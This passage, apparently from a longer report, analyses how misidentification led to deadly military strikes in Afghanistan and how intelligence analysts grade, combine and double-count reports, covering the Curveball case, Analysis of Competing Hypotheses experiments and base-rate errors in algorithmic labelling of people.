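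In the same exchange, the air controller with the troops stressed that "we really need PID," meaning positive identification, before anyone could drop bombs. Those words can easily become a request for the one finding that would permit an attack when the speaker is waiting to carry one out. The timeline's author thinks the controller and the gunship's commander both plainly wanted a strike. This is an interpretation of their words, but it fits what happened to the reports of children.

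The helicopters attacked about three hours later, so there was time to look again. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) called the rebuke from General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, unusually forceful. The rebuke also drew rare attention to how much ground troops relied on drones to know what was around them.

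### Takhar: two men and one telephone

On September 2, 2010, an American air strike hit a car in a convoy in Takhar, a province in northern Afghanistan. The military says the target was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's "shadow" deputy governor of the province, who was traveling under the name Zabet Amanullah. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, says that Amin and Amanullah were two different men and that the strike killed Amanullah.

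Clark interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and, unusually, senior officers of the special forces unit responsible. emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes her reconstruction at length. Information from a detainee in American custody led the unit to identify his relative Amin as the deputy governor. Analysts then monitored mobile phones to map the people around Amin, including someone in Kabul whose number he had been calling. They came to believe that Amin now had this person's SIM card and had begun to call himself Zabet Amanullah.

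From then on, the surveillance followed the telephone. If the analysts were wrong about the SIM card, they were now watching the man Amin used to call, and would learn more about the wrong person each week. In NPR's *Afghan Raids Common, But What If Target Is Wrong?* (2011), a NATO spokesman said that forces had tracked the target for nearly six months.

Information about Amanullah was easy to find. He had fought the Soviet occupation, had been active under the Taliban government, and had laid down his arms in 2001. By 2010 he was living openly in Kabul. That summer he went north to work on a relative's parliamentary campaign and appeared in the local media as part of it. The governor of Takhar told NPR that Amanullah was not an insurgent. Clark says that any local official could have confirmed that he and Amin were different people, and she adds in *The Takhar Case* (2014) that the unit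 failed to make even basic background checks.

When she put this to the special forces officers, they answered that they had been targeting the telephones, not a name, and that they considered the technical evidence irrefutable. This helps explain why nobody checked who Zabet Amanullah was, since an analyst who already regarded the name as an alias had little reason to research it. Asking officials in Takhar might also have tipped off the target, but analysts could have read the local news without that risk.

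The military has defended the strike firmly. The Joint Command of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, reported ten days later in *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) that a team of Afghan and NATO officials was "very confident" that the intended man had been in the car and had died. The team could not rule out civilian casualties, but said other passengers had carried weapons and video showed no campaign material on the outside of the vehicle. General David Petraeus, who by then commanded ISAF, was more emphatic in an interview the following January, quoted in *General David Petraeus* (Bailey, 2011). "We didn't think," he said. "In this case, with respect, we knew." He cited days of constant surveillance and other intelligence. Officials said they could not publish the proof without exposing secret methods.

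That evidence may show very well that the tracked man was in the car, and Clark doesn't dispute this. She objects to the earlier step of linking the telephone to a name, which a video of the convoy cannot settle. A record of the man's contacts with insurgents cannot settle it either. Amanullah did keep in touch with some Taliban fighters he knew, so such calls would be expected on either account of who the man was. The military's descriptions of the target also shifted. ISAF called him a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, an allied militant group, and Petraeus called him its head in Afghanistan.

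The most direct evidence came from Michael Semple, a Taliban specialist then at Harvard, who said he had found Muhammad Amin in Pakistan and interviewed him in early 2011. The man carried identification in that name and matched the personal details the Americans had. He said he had spoken to Amanullah by telephone about two days before the strike. A Taliban commander's word is weak evidence by itself, and the NATO spokesman said the meeting was impossible because later intelligence had confirmed Amin's death. But if the military was right, Semple met an impostor, and the governor and Clark's other witnesses didn't realize that Amanullah and Amin were one man leading a double life. On the public evidence, Clark's explanation is much better.

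No court has examined the question. A relative of the dead brought a claim in London over Britain's alleged role in compiling the list of people to capture or kill. A judge dismissed the claim in November 2013 for lack of evidence that a British police agency had taken part.

### Kunduz: a vague description that fitted the hospital

The Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 in northern Afghanistan, on September 28, 2015. American special forces and their Afghan partners fought their way back in two days later and held the police chief's compound against repeated attacks. By the night of October 2, the Americans had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. Their partners planned to clear an Afghan intelligence service compound about 500 meters away, which the Americans could not see.

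An AC-130 gunship flew in to help. Major General William Hickman led the Army's inquiry, and Hickman (2016), in *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres*, reconstructed what went wrong on board. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing. One of its main communications systems failed on the way. Over the city, the aircraft had to avoid a threat from the ground, and the position it moved to made its sensors less accurate. Then came these exchanges:

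1. An air controller with the American troops radioed the coordinates of the Afghans' objective. The crew's instruments placed them in the middle of a field.
2. The crew searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 meters away. It was the trauma hospital of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. The navigator asked whether this was the objective, and about 15 seconds later the controller said that it was.
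3. The navigator reported nine men in the compound. The controller, who could not see them, replied that the Taliban held the compound and so the nine were hostile.
4. The aircraft moved directly over the city, where its sensors worked better, and a crew member entered the coordinates again. They now pointed to another compound, about 400 meters northeast of the hospital, which he thought looked rather like a prison. This was the real objective.
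5. The crew asked for a description. The controller said that the objective had an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on its north side. The hospital roughly fitted, and the crew went back to watching it.

By the fourth step the crew could see the right building and had a good reason to prefer it, because it matched the coordinates. But the first attempt to use those coordinates had led to an empty field, which may have made the coordinates seem less trustworthy than a spoken description. The description was poor evidence, because many large compounds have a wall and several buildings. The crew could have read the hospital's coordinates to the controller and asked whether they were correct, and Hickman faulted the crew for not doing so.

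The confirmation in the second step was weaker than it sounded. The controller had checked with the ground commander, who had checked with the Afghans. The Afghans knew which compound they meant but could not see the aircraft's screen, and "the large compound" could accurately describe both their objective and the hospital. Later the crew asked whether it should hit the T-shaped building, and the controller cleared it to fire. According to Hickman's unclassified summary, neither the controller nor the ground commander had ever seen the objective, and they were again relying on what the Afghans had told them.

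The controller had mistaken the hospital for another compound, and he judged the nine men walking around it to be Taliban because of where he thought they were. Hickman found that this judgment directly violated the command's tactical guidance. The crew saw no one there commit a hostile act. One crew member complained that the controller was "being very vague," and the crew asked for clarification several times, but mostly about how to attack. By then the crew had largely made up its mind about what the building was.

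The gunship's crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m., after watching the hospital for 68 minutes, and fired 211 rounds in half an hour. From 2:19, MSF staff and a UN office called several American commands to say that the hospital was under attack, and the commands took almost twenty minutes to work out that their own aircraft was responsible. Hickman counted 30 dead, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

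Unlike the embassy in Belgrade, the hospital was correctly listed, but nobody compared the list with the target. The hospital had been in Central Command's no-strike database since October 2014, and MSF had sent its coordinates to several headquarters again as the fighting spread. But the crew did not have ready access to the database in flight, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. The headquarters on the ground had the hospital's location, but the crew told them which building it was aiming at only seconds before firing. The hospital also displayed no red cross or similar emblem that the crew could readily see at night, according to the same summary.

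The official accounts differ in emphasis. Hickman blamed "leadership failures at many levels." Central Command publicly cited human error, compounded by failures of process and equipment. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, rejected some of Hickman's general findings as unrelated to the direct cause of the strike. He concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but not that they had committed a war crime, since none of them knew the building was a hospital. CENTCOM (2016) reported that personnel had been disciplined and that aircraft now take off with the no-strike database on board. At Kunduz, the database would have helped only if the crew had looked up the place it was watching, because the coordinates it had received were those of the intelligence compound.

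### Kabul: a day's errands read as an attack

On August 26, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of the Islamic State killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On August 29, American drones followed a white Corolla for about eight hours.

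The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. He gave colleagues a lift, stopped at the group's office, and loaded containers of water to take home. The people watching thought the office was a militant hideout and the containers were explosives. A missile hit the car as he arrived home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

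Unlike the Belgrade databases, the video showed the scene accurately. Ahmadi did visit that office and load heavy containers, but containers of water and explosives can look alike from the air. The observers had started with the warning about a Corolla, so each ambiguous act seemed to add to the case against him, although it would have looked the same on any other working day. His employer and colleagues could have explained what he was doing, but nobody in the chain knew to ask them.

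Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike that autumn. He blamed confirmation bias (the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. The video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended adding someone to the strike team whose job is to challenge its reading of events. Such a person might have asked how an innocent driver would have acted differently that day.

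After the strike, officials at first cited a second, larger blast as proof that the car had carried a bomb. They later admitted that this was wrong, according to NPR. The military's initial investigation, which the New York Times obtained through a lawsuit and reported on in 2023, showed that analysts had noticed possible civilian casualties within minutes. The Pentagon acknowledged its mistake in mid-September, a week after the newspaper had used security-camera footage and interviews to trace Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike.

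### How often misidentification kills civilians

Five well-documented strikes cannot show how common such mistakes are, because inquiries and researchers pick out cases that are deadly, embarrassing or unusually easy to reconstruct. Clark says researchers rarely find all the pieces.

The largest public collection is a set of confidential Pentagon assessments that The New York Times obtained, covering more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties in the air war in the Middle East since 2014. Some of the files describe mistakes much like those in Uruzgan and Kabul. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, observers watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a position they believed the Islamic State was defending. American forces struck the building, and a review later found that the object was a child. In another case, forces attacked a car they thought held a bomb, but the people inside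 were a couple and their two children fleeing the fighting.

Each of these 1,300 reports exists because somebody alleged or noticed that civilians had been harmed, so they are not a random sample of the military's strikes. They leave out strikes that killed people whose deaths nobody reported, and they include allegations that proved unfounded. The force that carried out the strikes also made the assessments, and its investigators almost never visited the site. If they mainly reviewed the video that had misled the original observers, they could easily have repeated the mistake.

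Azmat Khan, the reporter who led the project, visited about a hundred casualty sites. Misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of the incidents she examined, but those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. One likely reason is that an attacker who mistakes a family home for a military position aims at the family itself, rather than at a real target with bystanders nearby. Her figures cover only places she could reach where harm was already suspected, so they do not measure how likely any particular strike is to rest on a false description.

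Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a federally funded research organization, has studied misidentification using the military's own records. He helped lead the research for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), whose foreword calls it the first comprehensive assessment of the problem. The team worked throughout Afghanistan with the support of the commanders there. Lewis told NPR that misidentification means forces see a vehicle or a person and wrongly believe it is hostile. NPR had shown him the Pentagon's review of a strike on a van during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State's leader in Syria. The Pentagon maintained that the men in the van were combatants who had ignored warning shots. Early reports also said that American helicopters had taken fire from the van, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that no one had fired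 from it.

Lewis told NPR that the case seemed very familiar because he had read "literally thousands" of others. His account is good evidence that the pattern recurs across wars and units. It can't be used to estimate how often the pattern occurs, because his cases, too, are ones in which civilians were reportedly hurt, and they exclude the thousands of strikes with no such report.

Any count also depends on whose findings it uses. A count based on the military's own conclusions would not include Takhar as a misidentification, because ISAF found that it had hit the right man. The count also depends on the definition used. Lewis's wording fits the convoy in Uruzgan exactly, but it fits Belgrade and Kunduz less well because the attackers there meant to hit a real military objective and confused it with another building.

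### What the five strikes share, and where they differ

In all five cases, somebody had information that could have stopped the strike, but it never reached the decision-maker in a usable form. Often it was not labeled as information about the target. The databases used for the Belgrade strike lacked the embassy's correct location, and the people who knew it did not know that anyone planned to bomb that street. Ahmadi's colleagues knew what was in his car but not that anyone was watching it. In Uruzgan and Kunduz, people assigned to watch the target had contrary evidence at the time. The drone crew in Uruzgan weakened that evidence when passing it to the commander. The gunship crew in Kunduz saw the right building but went back to the one that fitted a vague description.

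Each strike was also followed or preceded by a check that could hardly have failed. These checks made the people involved more certain without testing the doubtful step. In Belgrade, reviewers compared the coordinates with a database that held the same coordinates. In Takhar, investigators established that the missile had hit the man with the telephone, which was never in doubt. In Kunduz, the Afghans confirmed the compound, but they and the crew were picturing different ones.

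Haste explains only some of these errors. The crew over Kunduz had about an hour and the observers in Kabul had a working day, but officers had been preparing the Belgrade target for weeks, and analysts tracked the man in Takhar for nearly six months. Long surveillance helps only if analysts would see something different when their belief is false. In Takhar, a few minutes reading a local newspaper would have helped more than another month of telephone data.

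The descriptions also took different forms. For the Belgrade strike, the description was in a written target file that reviewers in several offices could examine before the attack, and for Takhar it was a name on a list. In Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul, people put the false description together while aircraft were overhead, mostly in speech and chat messages, so a formal vetting session days earlier could not have caught the mistake.

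For the same reason, no single check would have stopped all five strikes. A correct entry for the Chinese embassy would have saved it. At Kunduz a correct entry already existed, so a program that compared the gunship's aim point with the no-strike list could have raised an alarm. No list would have helped the families in Uruzgan or Ahmadi in Kabul, because they were on the move and observers misjudged what they were doing.

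## How analysts grade, combine and come to believe reports

The analysts who followed a telephone in Takhar for six months grew more confident that they had the right man without ever testing whether they did. Intelligence agencies try to prevent this by grading their sources, looking for confirmation and training analysts to consider rival explanations. The fullest public account of these safeguards failing concerns Iraq's supposed weapons programs before the 2003 invasion. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, investigated the failure and had access to all the documents the agencies had used. Its *Case Study* (2005) traces one man's invented story from his first interviews until the CIA withdrew it four years later.

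### One man and a hundred reports

In early 2000, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The foreign service would not let American officials question him. Instead, it passed its own interview reports to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from people. By September 2001, the Defense HUMINT Service had circulated almost 100 reports from him.

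Defense HUMINT did not try to check whether he was telling the truth. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought that validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts could check whether the story was consistent, technically plausible and in line with earlier intelligence, and they found that it was. But a well-informed liar can pass all of those checks, because none of them shows whether a source saw what he describes.

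Over the next two years, the agencies' language grew firmer, largely on the strength of Curveball's reports.

| Date | What officials wrote or said about Iraq's biological weapons |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on them. |
| December 2000 | Reporting "from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced them, but the agencies cannot confirm it. |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. |
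| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production units. |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence"). |

In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies attributed their account of the mobile factories to multiple sources. Apart from Curveball, each informant had supplied a single report. One, another asylum seeker, took back his story a year later. Another came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and Defense HUMINT had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. Analysts were using his report again by July, because nobody had withdrawn it or attached the notice to it. To know the report was unreliable, they would have had to remember the notice and recognize that the report was his.

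The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and recalled his reports in May. He had claimed to be present when an accident at a weapons site killed 12 workers in 1998, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq at the time.

### How contrary evidence came to support the story

The WMD Commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, since its government had used chemical weapons, hidden much of its nuclear program before 1991 and obstructed inspectors for years. But the commission criticized analysts because this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption," after which they wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. This is confirmation bias, which also contributed to the Kabul drone strike.

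In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures contradicted Curveball's description of an important site. A wall stood across the path that he said the mobile factories used. Analysts discounted this because the rest of his account seemed plausible, and some speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to fool satellites. When CIA officers asked Curveball about the wall three years later, he could not explain it.

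Analysts had good reason to consider deception, since Iraq had practiced it successfully. But if a clear path would have supported the story and a blocked path was put down to Iraqi deception, no picture of the site could count against the story. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Analysts made the same mistake with aluminum tubes that Iraq was buying. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts nevertheless thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and treated the rocket explanation as a "cover story."

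There were also doubts about Curveball himself. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In 2002, a representative of that service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal," because he assumed other sources supported the same conclusion.

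That December, a CIA group chief argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. The supposed corroboration, she said, showed only that he had been to the places he described. The leading analyst on the case replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting looked to the analyst for answers and played down the doubts in his written summary.

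Former officials disagree about who told the CIA's leaders what. The commission concluded that criticism of Curveball became less pointed when people wrote it down and as it moved up the chain of command. Reports of children in Uruzgan similarly grew weaker on their way to the ground commander. The commission found no sign that the doubts about Curveball reached Secretary of State Colin Powell before he used Curveball's story at the United Nations in February 2003, and no evidence that political pressure had altered the analysts' judgments.

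### Judgments built on other judgments

The commission called it "layering" when analysts built one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts. In 2002, for example, analysts saw tanker trucks at Iraqi ammunition depots and judged that some were moving chemical munitions. From the number of shipments, they inferred that Iraq had resumed production and had added much of its stockpile in the past year. They estimated the stockpile at 100 to 500 tons, mainly from gaps in Iraq's own accounts and from what its factories could produce, not from direct evidence of the weapons. If the trucks were carrying something else, the claims about new production lost most of their support.

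Even the apparent increase in truck traffic was doubtful. The United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, but the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. They may have seen more trucks only because they had more pictures.

Layering can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose a conclusion depends on three steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right if the earlier steps are right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. A reader who sees only the 80 percent for the last step will be far too confident in the conclusion.

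Through layering, confidence about one subject also raised confidence about another. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's reports turned them away from that view, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) noted that he had influenced judgments on subjects about which he had claimed no inside knowledge.

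Target records can be layered in the same way. When a database lists a clinic as a barracks, a decision aid may estimate that a strike there would kill no civilians. That estimate only restates the false label, but it looks like a separate and reassuring finding.

### Counting one report several times

Circular reporting occurs when one claim returns through several channels and people count it as several confirmations. The Curveball case was partly circular. The commission noted that frequent items on the same topic in the president's daily briefing gave an impression of confirmation, even when they all came from one source. However, the informants who seemed to support Curveball were different people, so their reports were weak or false rather than circular.

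The harm from this mistake can be calculated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts are considering 10,000 buildings, of which 1,000 are barracks. Informants correctly report half of the barracks, but they also report a tenth of the other buildings as barracks. A building is therefore five times as likely to be reported as a barracks if it is one.

| Independent reports that a building is a barracks | Actual barracks with that many reports | Other buildings with that many reports | Chance that such a building is a barracks |
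|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| One | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| Two | 250 | 90 | 74% |
| Three | 125 | 9 | 93% |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies them by five, so three reports raise them to 125 to 9.

If all three reports repeat one informant, the second and third would arrive whether or not he was right, so they rule out no further buildings. The chance of a barracks stays at 36 percent, but an analyst who counts three confirmations will believe it is 93 percent. Real reports often fall between independence and pure repetition, for instance when two informants have heard the same rumor. If each report after the first is only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the three reports together raise the chance to about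 44 percent.

Double counting also makes a mistake harder to correct. Suppose a new report arrives that is five times likelier if the building is not a barracks than if it is. An analyst who had correctly put the probability of a barracks at 36 percent would lower it to 10 percent and would probably call off an attack. An analyst who had reached 93 percent by double counting would lower it only to 74 percent and might still go ahead.

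In a system that merges many streams of data, as the Maven Smart System does, three matching entries may represent three observations, or one observation that two other offices copied. To tell which, a user needs each entry's provenance, a record of who made the claim, when, from what evidence, and who repeated it.

### NATO's two grades

Analysts receive some information about where a report came from. NATO forces grade each report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. The system is also called the Admiralty Code because British naval intelligence devised it during the Second World War.

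| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: completely credible |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

It makes sense to keep the grades separate because an honest source may pass on a false rumor and a habitual liar may sometimes tell the truth. The agencies blurred the two in the 2002 estimate when they described Curveball as a defector they deemed "credible." They apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted the man.

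In practice, the two grades are not very independent. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3. Irwin and Mandel, who reviewed the system in 2019, criticized its criteria as imprecise. They suggested that B2 is so common because it lets graders express trust in a report without sounding overconfident. If most reports get the same grade, analysts learn little about any one report from its grade.

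People also read the grades inconsistently. In 1975, Samet asked US Army captains to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given differently graded reports, and separately to assign a probability to each combination of grades. In about a third of cases, a captain's two answers conflicted or left the order of the combinations unclear.

The number grade can also mislead when the file is false, because it depends partly on whether a report agrees with earlier ones. Under an older version of the NATO standard, a 1 meant that another source had confirmed the information, and a 5 could mean that it contradicted previous reports. An accurate report that the soldiers had left and a clinic had moved in could therefore receive a 5. A copy of the old claim could receive a 1 if the grader did not realize it was a copy.

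### Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to counter confirmation bias. It is one of the best-known "structured analytic techniques," which Congress required American intelligence agencies to use after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, list eight steps. An analyst could apply them to the barracks that may have become a clinic:

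1. List every possible explanation. The building might be a barracks, a clinic or empty.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations as columns and the evidence as rows. Rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to distinguish the explanations.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it is the likeliest.
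6. Check whether the result would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name things to watch for in future.

Here is an invented matrix for the building:

| Evidence | Barracks | Clinic | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers slept there three years ago | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicles stop at the door every day | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nobody guards the gate | −1 | 0 | 0 |
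| Women carry infants inside each morning | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **0** | **−4** |

The clinic explanation ranks highest. The old report about soldiers, the sole basis of the target record, is removed at step 4 because it is compatible with all three explanations. An analyst who looked only for evidence supporting the barracks label might have stopped at that report and the vehicles.

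However, the scoring rule can favor a hypothesis that has almost no support. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second higher because the method does not count positive ratings. ACH also does not account for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was to begin with. And it does not define "consistent", so two analysts can fill in the same matrix differently.

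ACH also doesn't deal with circular reporting, since a claim that appears in two rows counts twice. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) describes an experiment in which some of the evidence was redundant in this way. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) recounts that ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and that this tendency grew when the researchers made the overlap more obvious.

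### Experiments on ACH

There is little evidence that ACH helps. The best-known positive result comes from Lehner and colleagues (2008), who gave people evidence in stages to see whether they would cling to their early beliefs. According to *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group showed less bias to begin with. The study split 24 people across four conditions, so either result could easily be due to chance.

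Mandel and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 British intelligence analysts, most fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, first took their organization's half-day ACH course and used the method in the test. The other half worked however they liked. All of them judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 attributes were in it, such as being under 40 or speaking a certain language. If the attributes are independent, Bayes' theorem gives the correct probabilities as 46, 31, 15 and 8 percent.

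The analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points, and the others by 21. That difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no sign that ACH helped. Random answers would have been off by 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. ACH users were much better at recognizing which attributes were informative, though this did not make their final answers more accurate.

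Dhami and colleagues then studied the same analysts' written work. Nine of the 25 ACH users picked the most likely tribe, as did eight of the 24 other analysts who gave an answer. Only three ACH users took account of the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 in the other group. Most ACH users also did not fully follow the method. Only five relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, as the scoring rule requires, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix.

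Most of the untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow weighed evidence both for and against each tribe. They did not show the one-sidedness that ACH is meant to correct, at least on a problem where they had no prior belief to defend.

Karvetski and Mandel tried to make the evidence more realistic. They recruited 227 Canadian university graduates online and asked them to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The evidence was expressed in words such as "likely" and came from informants with NATO grades such as A1 and C3. The ACH group's judgements were no more coherent than the control group's, and both groups revised their beliefs too little in response to the evidence. The researchers could not measure accuracy, because the cases had no correct answer. They also cite Whitesmith's (2019) experiment with an intelligence scenario, in which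 ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

### What ACH's defenders say, and what the experiments left out

Official support for ACH is strong. The US government wrote in a 2009 manual that ACH had proved highly effective with large amounts of data, but cited no evidence. Coulthart (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that ACH worked. Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the studies Coulthart reviewed were small and had mixed results.

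Heuer argued that ACH is especially useful in groups, where a matrix shows colleagues exactly where they disagree and makes the argument less personal. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger in those whose members started with similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

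Another objection is that real intelligence problems do not come with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. They are reasonable about the scoring, but they overlook two ways the tribe problem differed from targeting.

The experiment differed from the Minab case because the researchers supplied the hypotheses. Nearly everyone in both groups listed all four tribes, because the tribes were in the instructions. The officers who approved the target at Minab do not seem to have considered that the building might be a school. ACH's first step, listing the possible hypotheses, might have helped them, but this experiment could not test that step.

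The other difference is that all the information was true, whereas a target record may contain false information. The instructions mentioned that the captured man had taken a truth serum. The experiments give good reason to doubt that ACH makes people better at combining evidence, but they provide much less evidence about whether it would prompt somebody to question an old label.

### Methods that reduced error

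Two simple corrections did improve the British analysts' answers. The first was to adjust each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100 percent. If an analyst gave 20, 30, 40 and 30, for example, the researchers subtracted five from each. This adjustment reduced the average error by 35 percent. The second was to average the corrected answers of several analysts. Averaging all 50 brought the total reduction to 61 percent, leaving an error of about nine points, but groups of two or three achieved most of the benefit of averaging.

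Part of this improvement arose because an average avoids extreme values, and averaging random numbers also reduced the error considerably. But averaging the analysts' answers also made the order of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random numbers did not. ACH may even make pooling less effective. In the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, pooled judgments were more accurate before participants used ACH than afterwards.

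Short training can help as well. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a four-year series of forecasting tournaments in which less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent. Mandel (2015) taught analysts a simple way to lay out probability problems. Before the lesson, 53 percent of them always chose the option they had rated more likely, and afterwards 83 percent did.

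Other methods address confirmation bias more directly. The National Academies observe that people easily find reasons for an explanation they favor, but can also find reasons against it when required to. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who asked people to imagine how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. This made them less likely to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. In the Curveball case, an analyst looking at the wall could have asked whether an open path would have supported the story. If so, the wall should have counted against it.

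Pooling has limits outside the laboratory. Mandel (2019) recommends it to intelligence agencies but was skeptical of claims that an American intelligence prediction market, where participants bet on future events, had outperformed traditional analysis. More importantly, averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. If 50 analysts all read the same false barracks entry, their average answer will be a barracks. The WMD Commission saw this problem in the Iraq case, where sharing more information would not have been enough because most analysts already thought the same thing. It recommended creating groups with a license "to be troublesome," but warned that they would be an incomplete solution.

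All these experiments date from before analysts could easily consult a capable language model. Such a model might help with the step the ACH tests left out, by suggesting that an old barracks could now be a clinic or a school. But if every analyst consults the same model, they may all get the same suggestions and miss the same possibilities, so averaging their answers would remove less of the error.

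## Machine-made labels for people and objects

Software now writes some of the labels in the files that analysts read. A scoring program may list a man as a probable militant, and an image model may mark a shape as a rocket launcher. A wrong label is an upstream error for everyone who uses it, just like a wrong entry that an analyst typed.

### From examples to a label

A system that scores people usually works like this:

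1. Developers collect examples of people they believe to be militants.
2. They gather the same measurable facts, called features, about everyone in the population, such as whom each person calls and how often he changes phones.
3. A learning algorithm finds combinations of features that set the examples apart, then scores everyone by how closely they resemble the examples.
4. An officer picks a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets the label.

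A man can be labeled without anyone seeing him do anything hostile. The score measures how closely he resembles the examples, so its meaning depends on who the examples were. Image recognition follows the same steps. People name the objects in thousands of images, a model learns what those objects look like, and the software then draws boxes around similar shapes in new images. An analyst can check a label such as "truck" fairly easily by looking at the picture, but membership of an armed group is much harder to see.

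The doubt tends to disappear once the label enters a record. Suppose a man scores 83 out of 100 and the threshold is 80. The database stores the word "militant" next to his address, which somebody has verified, and a later reader can't tell that the address is a fact and the label an estimate. If contact with a known militant is one of the features, his brother's score rises too, and may now cross the threshold. The brother's label depends on the first one, although nobody has observed anything new about either man. Building one estimate on another in this way also misled analysts about Iraq, but software can do it to thousands of people overnight.

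### Why a good test can label many innocent people

Fighters are rare in most populations, so even a small false-alarm rate (the share of non-fighters wrongly flagged) produces many mistakes. In a hypothetical population of one million adults, 3 percent are fighters. A test that finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 27,000 fighters and 9,700 non-fighters.

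- It labels 27,000 of the 30,000 fighters.
- It also labels 9,700 of the 970,000 civilians.
- Of the 36,700 people it labels, about 26 percent are innocent.

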